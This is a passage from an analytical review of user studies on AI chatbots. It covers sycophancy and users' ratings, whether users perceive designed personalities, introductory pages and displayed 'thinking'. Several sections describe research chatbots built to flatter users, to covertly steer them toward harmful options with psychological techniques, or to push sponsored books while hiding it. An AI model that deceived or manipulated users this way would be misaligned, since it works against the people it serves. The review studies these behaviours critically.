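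Students achieved 49% of the possible improvement in the program's performance on average with the corrective chatbot, compared with 5% with the sycophantic one (p = 0.003). Yet their ratings of how helpful, reliable and enjoyable the chatbots were did not differ significantly. This gives some support to the idea that bluntness, rather than disagreement, lowered the Duke assistant's ratings. But a study of 24 people could easily miss a moderate difference in ratings, and a student with a broken program has more reason to welcome a correction than someone defending the four-day week.

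Bo and colleagues say that 71% of the students did not notice the sycophancy. In the interviews, seven students described a difference related to it, such as one chatbot being more agreeable. Five noticed something else, such as the tone or the depth of the explanations, and the other twelve noticed no difference. The ratings suggest slightly more awareness. Students gave the corrective chatbot higher scores for offering alternative ideas (p = 0.02) and felt that they had improved more with it (p = 0.04). Some had noticed that the chatbots' answers differed but attributed this to their own prompts. One student thought they had done badly with the sycophantic chatbot because they had asked uninformed questions.

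*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who noticed sycophancy in ordinary use, recognising it from flattering words. Some changed the assistant's instructions, and others switched to a different assistant. Because the study describes people who noticed, it can't show how many others didn't, but it does show that users who notice flattery may not want it.

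### Advice about a quarrel

Disagreement lowers users' approval of the assistant more clearly when the advice concerns their own conduct. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in total.

In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves as the poster in one of four quarrels from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all four posters were. Participants then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. One experiment also varied whether the reply was warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like, and the other varied whether participants were told that a person or an AI had written it. Because the problem was imagined, these participants were closer to onlookers than to users.

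In the third experiment, 800 people each recalled a quarrel of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were with the sycophantic replies. Most scales run from 1 to 7, and the trust scales run from 0 to 7.

| | Imagined quarrel, tone varied | Imagined quarrel, stated author varied | Real quarrel, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
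| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's capability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

All of these effects were statistically significant. "Repair" covers apologising, acting to improve things and changing one's own behaviour. In letters to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of participants who received non-sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received sycophantic ones.

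The effects were smallest in the live chats. People who know both people in a quarrel may be harder to sway than people who have only read about one. The real quarrels were also chosen to be ambiguous, while in the imagined ones forum users had already judged the person to be in the wrong.

The non-sycophantic chatbot in the live experiment was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", although nobody had established who was at fault. It was not designed to be accurate. Some users had presumably behaved quite well and were told otherwise, and the chatbot would have deserved their low ratings. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and say that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee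 and colleagues, 2025), reports that two ordinary chatbots, GPT-4o and GPT-5, endorsed users' actions about as often as the sycophantic chatbot did when given the same conversations. The live experiment is therefore better described as comparing a chatbot about as approving as ordinary ones with a chatbot instructed to disapprove of whatever the user had done.

In the same earlier version, participants writing about their impressions of the AI described it as objective or unbiased in 7% of responses after sycophantic replies and 8% after non-sycophantic ones, not a significant difference (p = 0.18). Cheng and colleagues worry that people mistake an echo of their own views for neutral advice. Some clearly did, but more than nine in ten in each group didn't mention objectivity, so we can't tell much from the percentages about what most of them thought. In the live chats, neither chatbot was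 objective, because each had been given its verdict before the participant told the story. The 8% who called the non-sycophantic AI objective may have been as mistaken as the 7% who said this of the sycophantic one. Asking participants directly whether the AI had taken sides would be a better test.

The experiment that varied tone comes closest to separating manner from disagreement. A warm tone made no significant difference to how far people thought they were in the right or to their willingness to repair the relationship. It may have made a difference to trust in the adviser's integrity, where the statistical model gives an interaction of −0.57 between warmth and sycophancy. If the model takes the neutral tone as its starting point, as the reported percentages suggest, then the advantage of sycophancy was 0.61 points in a neutral reply and

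$$0.61 - 0.57 = 0.04$$

points in a warm one. In other words, when both replies were warm, people trusted the integrity of the one that said they were wrong almost as much as that of the one that took their side.

That would encourage anyone trying to build an honest assistant that people like, but the result is fragile. The confidence interval only just reaches zero, and the 2025 version attaches the same estimate to willingness to use the AI again. Warmth didn't significantly reduce sycophancy's advantage in ratings of quality or capability. On this evidence, a better manner might recover some of the approval an assistant loses by disagreeing, but users probably also rate it lower for the disagreement itself.

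Participants rated replies lower when they believed an AI had written them, but sycophancy had no detectably smaller effect on their judgement of the quarrel. A low opinion of an assistant therefore gives users little protection against its flattery.

### Three weeks of personal advice

Users might see through a flattering assistant after using it for longer. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of repeated use as part of five studies with 3,075 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. They compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one and, in two of the studies, with one that challenged the user's views. All the chatbots had the same instructions about tone. GPT-4o tends to validate people by default, so the researchers added a second step to remove validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies.

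They also checked the chatbots from both viewpoints, which few of the studies described so far have done. They used benchmarks and an LLM judge to assess the content of the messages, and asked participants how validating or challenging they had found the chatbot. The chatbots passed both checks, so any difference in approval can't be explained by users missing the behaviour altogether.

In one of the single-conversation studies, 391 people discussed a personal situation with the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot. They rated the sycophantic one higher for emotional support (by 0.54 standard deviations) and for making them feel validated and recognising their strengths (0.73). Ratings for practical advice and new perspectives did not differ significantly (0.07).

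In the longest study, 1,364 people either had no chatbot or were asked to hold 12 conversations with one of the three chatbots over three weeks. They discussed something possibly unwise that they were doing or considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People with the sycophantic chatbot consistently felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards than people with either of the others. They showed no sign of tiring of the agreement. Their feeling of being understood grew over the three weeks, and grew faster than with the neutral chatbot, although neither chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

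By then, people with the sycophantic chatbot were almost as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. The remaining gap was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than for people with the neutral chatbot. They were also less satisfied with their offline social lives (5.51 out of 7, against 5.70; p = 0.022), though they spent no less time with other people. Both effects are small, at about 0.2 standard deviations, and the satisfaction measure was exploratory. Comparing the two chatbots doesn't show whether the sycophantic one lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it. That would require a comparison with the group that had no chatbot.

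Ibrahim and colleagues then had 500 other people briefly try all three chatbots, without labels, and choose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging chatbot more often said that it gave the most objective advice. So at least some users recognise a less flattering assistant when they can compare it with a more flattering one, and prefer it for that reason. An average rating wouldn't show that 45.4% of people preferred a chatbot other than the sycophantic one.

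### Where approval levels off

The sycophantic chatbot won in these experiments, but extra sycophancy didn't raise ratings in the Duke study, because the comparisons were different. Cheng and colleagues' disapproving chatbot, Ibrahim and colleagues' neutral one and Duke's objective version were all less agreeable than an ordinary assistant, and in each case people preferred something more agreeable. Only the Duke study also tested whether people would like an assistant better if it were more agreeable than usual, and the ratings didn't rise.

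Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, asked a much larger group the same question and found that ratings fell. They had 1,510 Americans make ten decisions each, from a set of 30 that included investing money, estimating a tax bill and sharing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They had no AI for about a third of the decisions, and for the rest they talked to a chatbot that was either about as sycophantic as ordinary assistants or more so.

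An LLM judge, which the researchers checked against human raters, confirmed the difference. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if it supported the user's leaning, and the more sycophantic one was 59 points more likely. Users found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful (p < 0.01) and less enjoyable (p < 0.05), and were somewhat less willing to use it again (p < 0.10). They had a reason to answer the last question carefully, because for 1% of participants the answer decided which chatbot they got later.

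The chatbot was useful despite its ordinary sycophancy. It improved accuracy on decisions with a correct answer by 0.12 standard deviations compared with having no AI. It also brought people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together, although 82% of the 249 researchers surveyed had expected it to push them apart. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people are used to assistants agreeing with them and discount that agreement, so they are misled mainly when an assistant agrees more than they expect.

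If approval does level off near the sycophancy of today's ordinary assistants, developers who follow users' ratings have little reason to make them more or less sycophantic. OpenAI did go too far in 2025 with a ChatGPT update, which it soon withdrew. At Duke, users of the baseline were the most satisfied, even though it gave up a correct answer under pressure far more often than the objective version did.

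## Chatbot personalities that users do not perceive as designed

Developers try to give assistants personalities, but users may perceive a different personality from the intended one. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) describes a released chatbot's persona as the product of many choices, including the training data, the fine-tuning, the system prompt and sometimes a public document setting out the character the developer wants. The paper also cites a 2024 finding that models drifted significantly from their instructions within about eight turns, so the persona may not last.

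Experimenters usually start from the Big Five, the traits psychologists most often use to describe people. These are extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness to experience and neuroticism (a tendency to be anxious and emotionally unstable). To give a chatbot one of these traits, they can describe the trait to the model in adjectives, prescribe wording that people with it tend to use, or change the chatbot's voice. They can then check the result by giving the chatbot a personality questionnaire about itself, having onlookers rate its conversations, or asking its users.

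### An introverted chatbot in Munich

Völkel, Schoedel and colleagues (2022) tested wording cues at LMU Munich in *User Perceptions of Extraversion in Chatbots after Repeated Use*. They built three chatbots, designed to seem extraverted, average and introverted, that asked people about the day's stress over Telegram. Thirty-four people used each chatbot for four days. The chatbots followed fixed scripts, so the messages did contain the cues.

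The extraverted chatbot wrote long, informal messages with emojis, exclamation marks and words like "perfecttt", and often used the user's name. The introverted one mostly wrote shorter, more formal messages, avoided contractions and emojis, and tended to use rarer words such as "transpire". The average one had none of these features.

Users rated each chatbot on the extraversion part of a standard personality questionnaire, the BFI-2. On a scale from 1 to 5, the mean scores were 4.01 for the extraverted chatbot, 3.41 for the average one and 3.32 for the introverted one. People score 3.23 on average, so even the introverted chatbot seemed slightly more extraverted than a typical person. Its score did not differ significantly from the average chatbot's, although a study of 34 people could be too small to detect a difference of a few tenths of a point.

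Users noticed the cues. In their own words, they described the chatbot designed to be introverted as formal, professional and "straight to the point", which suggests conscientiousness more than introversion.

Introversion is hard to convey in text because much of it is not doing things. At a party, we can see when someone has the chance to speak but stays quiet. The introverted Munich chatbot had to write every day and ask all its questions, like the other two. Völkel and colleagues suggest that a truly introverted chatbot might have waited for the user to write first, but that would have made it a poor stress diary.

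A short message is also ambiguous, since it could come from someone shy, someone efficient or a program with limited abilities. Users described the average chatbot, which had no cues, as "robotic" and "clinical". On the questionnaire, someone with no opinion about whether a chatbot is outgoing will choose the middle answer, which counts as average extraversion rather than low. The introverted chatbot also introduced itself as interested in psychology and books, a sociable feature that the average one lacked.

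Users may have seen no meaningful difference between the chatbots partly because the questionnaire used statements, such as "is less active than other people", that are hard to apply to a program. Dregger, Petz and colleagues (2026), in *The Artificial Personality Model*, ran three experiments with 395 people and found in the third that the BFI-2 gave unreliable results for chatbots. They were developing a rival questionnaire, but extraversion did not emerge as a distinct trait in their own data either.

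### What chatbots report about themselves

Giving a personality questionnaire to a chatbot is much cheaper than recruiting users to rate it. *Can LLM "Self-report"?* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether chatbots' answers match what users perceive. The researchers made 500 chatbots from GPT-4o, using five adjectives such as "energetic" or "unenergetic" to instruct each one to be extremely high or low on one trait. Each chatbot filled in three personality questionnaires. One person then used it for a task, such as planning a trip or learning about a complex topic, and rated its personality.

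The table shows how far apart the "high" and "low" chatbots were on a five-point scale, averaged over the study's five tasks, and how well the chatbots' answers correlated with users' ratings.

| Trait | Gap in chatbots' answers | Gap in users' ratings | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 3.6 | 0.7 | 0.20 |
| Agreeableness | 3.4 | 2.4 | 0.58 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.7 | 0.6 | 0.25 |
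| Neuroticism | 3.8 | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| Openness | 3.6 | 0.5 | 0.23 |

Of the five traits, users clearly perceived only agreeableness, although a developer going by the chatbots' answers would conclude that all five had come through about equally strongly. When the chatbots gave emotional support, users rated those designed to be conscientious no higher for conscientiousness than those designed to be unconscientious (3.93 against 3.97).

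The chatbots' answers were consistent, with average correlations of 0.85 or more between questionnaires. But a model prompted to be extremely energetic will rate itself as full of energy, whether or not it behaves that way when planning a holiday. The answers mostly confirm that the model interpreted its instructions correctly, so they are poor evidence of how it behaves or how users perceive its behaviour.

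The low correlations are less bad than they look. Zou and colleagues cite an analysis in which people's descriptions of themselves correlated at only 0.36 with other people's descriptions of them. Each chatbot also had just one user, and a single person's ratings are noisy. Still, people may know things about themselves that others can't see, whereas a chatbot's personality is useful to a developer only if users notice it.

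Users gave the chatbots designed for low extraversion an average extraversion rating of 3.27, almost the same as Munich's introverted chatbot. They recognised low agreeableness much more easily (1.69), presumably because a message can contain rudeness. The chatbots designed to be highly neurotic reached only 2.76 for neuroticism, which is still on the calm side. GPT-4o may have kept its usual calm tone. Zou and colleagues report no independent coding of the transcripts, so it is unclear whether the messages lacked anxiety or users overlooked it.

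The chatbots' answers also hardly predicted whether people liked using them. The correlations between those answers and users' ratings of the experience never exceeded 0.19, while users' ratings of the chatbot's personality correlated with their ratings of the experience at up to 0.76. The halo effect probably inflates the 0.76 figure, because the same person supplied both ratings.

### Traits in text and in speech

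Yamamoto and Komatani (2026), in *Personality Expression in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, studied which traits onlookers can perceive. They had GPT-4 rewrite one speaker's lines in ten Japanese conversations to express a high or low level of a trait, leaving the other speaker's lines unchanged. Crowd workers then rated the rewritten speaker's personality. The correlation between the intended and rated levels of each trait was 0.39 for agreeableness, 0.31 for conscientiousness, 0.27 for extraversion, 0.23 for openness and only 0.09 for neuroticism.

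Changing one trait also affected ratings of others. Making the speaker more extraverted raised ratings of agreeableness almost as much as ratings of extraversion. Yamamoto and Komatani had reason to expect some overlap, because when they first analysed onlookers' ratings of people in 155 recorded conversations, three dimensions accounted for 86% of the variation across the five traits. They therefore combined extraversion with openness and agreeableness with conscientiousness, and tested these two pairs and neuroticism in text and then in speech.

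For speech, they added cues to a synthetic voice. The extraverted and open speaker said "hai" ("yes") while the other person was talking. The agreeable and conscientious one waited three seconds, rather than half a second, before replying. The neurotic one began with hesitation sounds and alternated between slow and fast speech.

| Trait setting | Correlation with matching rating, text | Correlation with matching rating, speech |
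|---|---|---|
| Extraversion and openness | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Agreeableness and conscientiousness | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Neuroticism | 0.14 | 0.28 |

Speech made neuroticism easier to perceive. Hesitation is easy to hear but hard to write without making the speaker look odd. Speech also nearly removed the effect of the extraversion setting on ratings of agreeableness and conscientiousness (0.43 in text, 0.09 in speech), but it did not help with the other two pairs. The paper's abstract says that only extraversion and openness come across reliably in text, which is hard to reconcile with agreeableness having the highest correlation of the five separate traits.

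People who perceive a chatbot's intended trait may also infer other traits from it. In *Robots with Attitudes* (2025), people read a chat with either an agreeable or a disagreeable chatbot. They rated the agreeable chatbot far more agreeable (5.00 against 2.38), as its designers intended, but also more conscientious, emotionally stable and intelligent. If people also trusted it more, that might be because it seemed more intelligent.

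A voice can also fail to convey the intended trait. *Exploring the Interplay Between Voice, Personality, and Gender in Human-Agent Interactions* (Hackney, Zangari and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 388 students at Georgia Tech listened to synthetic voices reading the same passage. The researchers made the voices from recordings of two men and two women, with one self-described extravert and one self-described introvert of each gender. Each student heard either both female voices or both male ones.

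Students perceived the intended difference between the female voices but not between the male ones. Based on the test statistics for the first voice each student heard, a random student who heard the extraverted female voice had about an 83% chance of giving a higher extraversion rating than a random student who heard the introverted one. For the male voices the chance was 49%, about what guessing would give.

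This result comes from only four voices, so it is weak evidence about men's and women's voices in general. The introverted male voice had a Southern American accent, which may have affected how students judged it. Hackney and colleagues chose the speakers based on their self-descriptions and did not check acoustically that the voices differed in ways that suggest extraversion. A man who calls himself outgoing may not sound outgoing when he reads a passage about job burnout. The students may therefore have missed a difference between the male voices, or there may have been no difference to hear.

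### Attitude, authority and reasoning

In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) built eight versions of a GPT-4o agent that asked for donations to a fictional wildlife charity. Each was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and rational or emotional. Before their main experiment, they checked both the messages and people's perceptions.

The messages were checked by generating 800 replies and counting words in categories that psychologists associate with these styles. Optimistic and pessimistic agents differed as planned. Emotional agents used more emotional words, and rational agents used more numbers but not the extra articles and prepositions specified in their prompt. The difference was less clear for authority. Submissive agents said "I" more often, but authoritative agents did not use significantly more "we" or more expressions of certainty.

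Next, 193 people each chatted with one agent for three minutes and chose which of the two styles it had on each dimension. They identified its attitude correctly 88.6% of the time, its reasoning 73.6% and its authority 59.1%. Answers of "I am not sure" counted as wrong.

Some combinations of traits did clearly worse than these averages. Only 23% to 24% of people recognised optimistic submissive agents as submissive, compared with 58% to 65% for pessimistic ones. Genç and colleagues suggest that cheerfulness sounds confident, which hides the submissiveness. People recognised optimistic rational agents as rational around 80% of the time, but pessimistic ones only 38% to 49% of the time, perhaps because gloomy statistics about dying animals seem emotional. Testing each trait separately would not have revealed these problems.

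### When a trait seems to have no effect

In the main experiment, 360 other people talked to the agents and decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate. Participants trusted pessimistic agents slightly less (by 0.22 points, p = .02), while authority and reasoning had no significant effect on trust. The result for authority could mean that people trust authoritative and submissive agents equally, or that too few people perceived the difference for it to affect their trust.

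The results of the check show how much an effect could shrink. About 77% of people with an authoritative agent recognised it as authoritative. If unsure answers were equally common for both kinds of agent, about 48% of people with a submissive agent also thought it authoritative. Suppose that trust depends only on whether people perceive authority. The difference in trust between the two groups would then be

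$$(0.77 - 0.48) \times \text{effect of perceived authority} \approx 0.3 \times \text{effect of perceived authority}$$

An effect of one point would appear as 0.3 points, and the study would need about ten times as many people to detect it.

Experts can't settle which explanation is right by checking the agents' messages. Clinicians or linguists could confirm that an agent's messages are submissive, and users could still see the agent as confident. Something close to this happened with the pessimistic, rational agents. Most people did not identify them as rational, even though rational agents in general used far more numbers. To interpret the lack of an effect on trust, researchers need to know what people like the participants perceived.

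Designers still need to check the messages themselves, because a test can show that users didn't perceive the intended personality, but not why. For authority, the word counts suggest the model only partly followed its instructions, so better instructions might help. If a trained reader had found the messages unmistakably submissive, the designers would need different cues.

Automated checks can also miss a trait that people perceive. In *Can LLMs Generate Behaviors for Embodied Virtual Agents Based on Personality Traits?* (Han, Kwon and colleagues, 2025), a program trained to detect personality in text classed the same share of lines, 68%, as extraverted for both an extraverted and an introverted character in a negotiation. Thirty people who watched videos of the characters negotiating or having a friendlier conversation rated the extraverted one clearly higher for extraversion. They could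 also see gestures and hear voices, but most said the words had influenced them more.

A failed check with users doesn't make a null result worthless. A developer who only wants to know whether a particular prompt raises trust has an answer, if the study was large enough. What the developer can't conclude is that the trait itself has no effect on trust. Nor does a failed check prove that the trait had no influence, since people may respond to something they don't report, as Li and colleagues proposed for their exercise coach. In Munich, people wrote about 16 more words per stressful event to the introverted chatbot than to the average one, though they rated the two almost equally extraverted. (The chatbots also worded their questions differently, which may explain it.)

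How researchers check whether users noticed a personality also affects the result. Asking whether an agent was authoritative or submissive tells people what to look for, so they may recognise a style they would otherwise have missed. Völkel and colleagues avoided this by having users describe each chatbot in their own words before seeing the questionnaire. Even people who know what to look for can miss a change in personality. In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let 60 people set a chatbot's personality themselves with eight sliders. Most perceived the changes as intended, and some described the chatbot going from "borderline rude" to "respectful" as they raised its decency, but 15 of the 60 said moving the sliders had little impact.

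Dropping the participants who failed the check and analysing the rest would undo the random assignment, because people who notice an agent's style probably differ from those who don't, for example in how attentively they read. It is safer to run the check on a separate group before the main experiment and rewrite any agent that people don't recognise. Genç and colleagues ran such a check beforehand and kept all eight agents.

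## Hidden aims that users miss and introductions that change their ratings

The designers wanted users to notice those personalities. An assistant can also have an aim that its designers hide from users, such as selling a particular product, and users may rate it highly because they don't know about the aim. Reading something that raises or lowers users' expectations can also change their ratings, even when the assistant's behaviour stays the same.

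### Agents that secretly steered people's choices

In a 2025 experiment, 233 people each made three decisions with the help of an agent built on GPT-4o. Half the participants dealt with purchases, such as a fitness tracker, and half with emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. For each decision, they read what a hypothetical user needed and saw four options. The researchers had designed one option to suit the user and three to be harmful in some way, for example over the long term. Participants rated the options from 1 to 10, talked to the agent for at least ten turns, and rated the options again.

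One agent was neutral and tried to help. The other two secretly steered people towards one of the harmful options, and one of them also had a list of psychological techniques to use. The table shows how often people switched to a harmful option and what they wrote about the agent afterwards.

| | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Purchases:** switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
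| Called the agent helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Mentioned signs of influence | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| **Emotional problems:** switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Called the agent helpful | 87.2% | 86.5% | 75.6% |
| Mentioned signs of influence | 2.6% | 8.1% | 9.8% |

The researchers describe users' opinions of the agents as comparable, and take this as a sign that the steering was covert. For purchases, that description is wrong about the agent with the techniques. The share of users who called it helpful was 19 points lower than for the neutral agent (p = 0.03 after correction; 95% confidence interval about 5 to 32 points). "Comparable" better describes the agent that had only the hidden aim. For emotional problems, users rated its advice slightly sounder than the neutral agent's (7.76 out of 10, against 7.18), though the difference was not significant. But with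 about 40 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate drop in approval.

The 19-point gap is visible only in comparison with a neutral agent. A developer who saw that 79% of users found an assistant helpful would probably not suspect that it was working against those users.

More people may have noticed the steering than the table suggests, because the researchers didn't ask directly whether the agent had tried to influence them. They counted only people who mentioned it when describing their overall impressions. People who noticed also didn't always disapprove. For purchases, 11 people mentioned influence by the agent that used the techniques, but only eight called that agent unhelpful, so at least three mentioned its influence without calling it unhelpful.

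Many people approved of an agent that had misled them, which isn't surprising, since someone who now believes the harmful option is best has a reason to be grateful for the advice. With a real purchase, they might change their minds when the extra costs arrived, but these products were fictional and people rated the agent straight after the conversation.

### Undisclosed advertising

Hidden advertising is a more ordinary kind of steering. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. Participants used either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers randomly chose one in five books to be sponsored and promoted them in different ways.

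After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The last column gives the average share of those answers that were correct, with people who reported no bias counted as zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
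| Chatbot, listed first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Only 22.3% of people reported any bias when the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and 14.6% when it was also hiding the persuasion. These figures probably include some false alarms. The published scores imply that about 12% of people using the search page and 10% of those whose chatbot merely listed sponsored books first also reported bias, and they were not much better than chance at saying which books it favoured. The concealed persuasion therefore raised reports of bias by only a few points, although it raised the share choosing a sponsored book by 14 points compared with the chatbot that only listed them first.

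Satisfaction ratings did not reveal the persuasion either. Every group that used a chatbot, including the groups with a persuasive one, rated the experience higher than the search group did. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and 30% to 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. When the researchers then revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups with a persuasive chatbot, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it.

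These users may have been right to be satisfied. The sponsored books were picked at random from lists of popular titles, so people who chose one didn't necessarily get a worse book. But chatbots can also steer people towards clearly worse options. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, offered people two virtual index funds, one better in every respect. A chatbot promoting the worse fund reduced the share of people who chose the better one by almost 30 percentage points. It was just as influential when the researchers presented it as a bank's chatbot and disclosed the bank's interest.

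The researchers could clearly see the persuasion in the book chatbot's messages once they knew what to compare. The chatbot described sponsored books at much greater length than the others (67 more words on average) and nearly always more enthusiastically. A user sees only a chatbot that is keen on one book, as a good bookseller might be. Clinical or other expert training might not help an observer much here, because they would also need to know which books were sponsored or to compare many conversations.

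The warning and labels told users about the sponsorship without changing how the chatbot wrote. People became better at identifying the promoted books, but the share choosing one fell by only 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of 1, so the labels may have helped somewhat. The score of 35.1% may understate how many people noticed the labels, because participants had to say whether the chatbot was biased, and some may have seen a label without concluding that the advice was slanted. Salvi and colleagues suggest something similar.

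An earlier study of advertising suggests that people do miss labels. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) had 179 people use a chatbot with no advertisements, unlabelled ones or labelled ones. In the groups that saw advertisements, between 67% and 88% of people noticed products or brands in the replies, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant thought the chatbot "was just giving suggestions". About half of the people shown labels did not notice them.

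Users found replies with unlabelled advertisements more credible and helpful than replies with none. In a separate benchmark test, an LLM judge scored the advertising version lower in every category. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the judge assessed a smaller model on different tasks. The user study also had only about 30 participants for each combination of model and type of advertising. When Tang and colleagues told participants that the replies they had read contained advertising, many called the practice manipulative and intrusive.

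### Telling users how good a model is

What people learn about an assistant before using it can also affect their ratings. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, gave 162 people one of six models, three from the GPT family and three from the Claude family. Each person first saw a web page listing the name, release year and scores for abilities such as reasoning of a weak, middling or strong model from the same family. The page *matched* the model the person would use, *oversold* it by describing a stronger one, or *undersold* it by describing a weaker one. Participants then worked with their assigned model to recreate an image, write to an employer and invent funny acronyms.

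| Average rating before use | Undersold | Matched | Oversold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful and easy to use (1–5) | 3.96 | 4.05 | 4.21 |
| Intelligent (1–7) | 4.79 | 5.33 | 5.46 |

The differences between the oversold and undersold groups were significant (p = 0.029 for usefulness and p = 0.0009 for intelligence). According to one paragraph in the paper, users gave these ratings before they saw the introductory page, in which case the page couldn't have caused the differences. That is probably a mistake, since the rest of the paper treats the ratings as a response to the page.

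After the three tasks, ratings had risen in the undersold group and fallen in the oversold one. Morabito and colleagues say the gap narrowed but did not close, and they base their title on this. However, they show it only in a chart of the changes and don't test whether the remaining gap could be due to chance.

They also found that the more a page had oversold a model, the more the model's rating fell. This doesn't show that the page had a lasting effect. Even if people had forgotten the page completely and judged only the model, ratings would have fallen most among those who had seen the most flattering page, because their ratings started highest.

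The groups are also difficult to compare after use because they used different models. Nobody can oversell the strongest model in a family by describing a stronger one, so two thirds of the oversold group had the weakest models and none had the strongest, while the undersold group had the reverse. If the oversold group still gave higher ratings at the end despite having worse models, the page's influence would be more impressive.

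The difference in models is a bigger problem for the finding that the page changed how people wrote prompts. On the acronym task, the oversold group sent more messages than the undersold group, and their messages were shorter and came in quicker succession. The undersold group's messages more often built on the model's suggestions, and their final acronyms were less close to the model's wording. Morabito and colleagues attribute these differences to the page. But someone whose model keeps producing poor acronyms has good reason to type "try again", whatever they read beforehand, and the published comparisons of messages don't adjust for which model people used. The differences were weak or inconsistent on the other two tasks. The acronym task also always came last, so time spent with the model could have mattered as much as the kind of task.

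An LLM judge gave significantly higher scores to finished work done with stronger models (p = 0.0006), but the introduction page made no significant difference (p = 0.28). After adjusting for the model, the oversold group scored an estimated 0.3 or so standard deviations higher than the undersold group, with a confidence interval from roughly −0.2 to 0.8, so the study doesn't rule out that a flattering introduction improves people's work.

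Morabito and colleagues conclude that changes in users' opinions came from their experience of using the model, not from what they produced. Task scores hardly predicted these changes (standardised coefficients of −0.01 for usefulness and 0.11 for intelligence). Whether the model had met users' expectations was a good predictor (0.47 and 0.50). But this strong link is unsurprising, because saying that a model exceeded your expectations is nearly the same as saying that your opinion of it improved. The task scores were also noisy. The judge's scores correlated with human raters' scores at only 0.30, about as well as the raters' scores correlated with each other.

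### Showing the assistant's "thinking"

Many assistants now display text about what they are "thinking" before they reply. Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026), in *Watching AI Think*, tested how such text affects ratings. They had 234 people each describe two problems to a chatbot, one about a habit and one about their feelings, and get one suggestion for each. Before each suggestion, one group saw a five-second panel with a statement that the chatbot aimed to be empathetic and supportive. Another group saw a statement that it aimed to rely on evidence and expert guidance, and a third saw no panel. GPT-4o wrote the suggestions from the same instructions for all three groups.

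| Average rating | Supportive thinking | Expert thinking | No thinking shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy (0–100) | 55.6 | 52.2 | 45.8 |
| Understanding and trust (0–100) | 65.4 | 71.6 | 61.7 |
| Warmth (1–7) | 4.71 | 4.22 | 4.01 |
| Competence (1–7) | 5.29 | 5.58 | 5.19 |

Compared with no panel, the supportive statement significantly raised ratings of empathy and warmth, and the expert statement raised ratings of understanding and trust. Neither significantly affected ratings of competence or respect, or people's desire to use the chatbot again. The pause alone doesn't explain the results, because both panels lasted five seconds but raised different ratings.

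The statements came from a separate instruction and did not affect the suggestions. A chatbot could therefore promise empathy and then give the same advice it would have given without the promise. Some people noticed the mismatch, and one complained that the thinking had led them to expect a more empathetic and personal answer. Others found the supportive statements patronising or fake.

The empathy that users perceived came from a kind sentence on the screen, which they could reasonably count as part of what the chatbot had expressed. But an expert or LLM judge who received only the final suggestions would find no intended difference between the groups and might wrongly conclude that users had imagined one.

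Visible reasoning can also affect whether people follow advice. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) found that showing an AI's reasoning increased the share of final decisions that agreed with the AI from 88.7% to about 90%. When participants had relevant information that they knew the AI lacked, agreement rose from 77.3% to between 81% and 82%, although the reasoning should have given them no more cause to ignore that information. The length of the reasoning made no difference.

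### Separating the effects of behaviour and expectations

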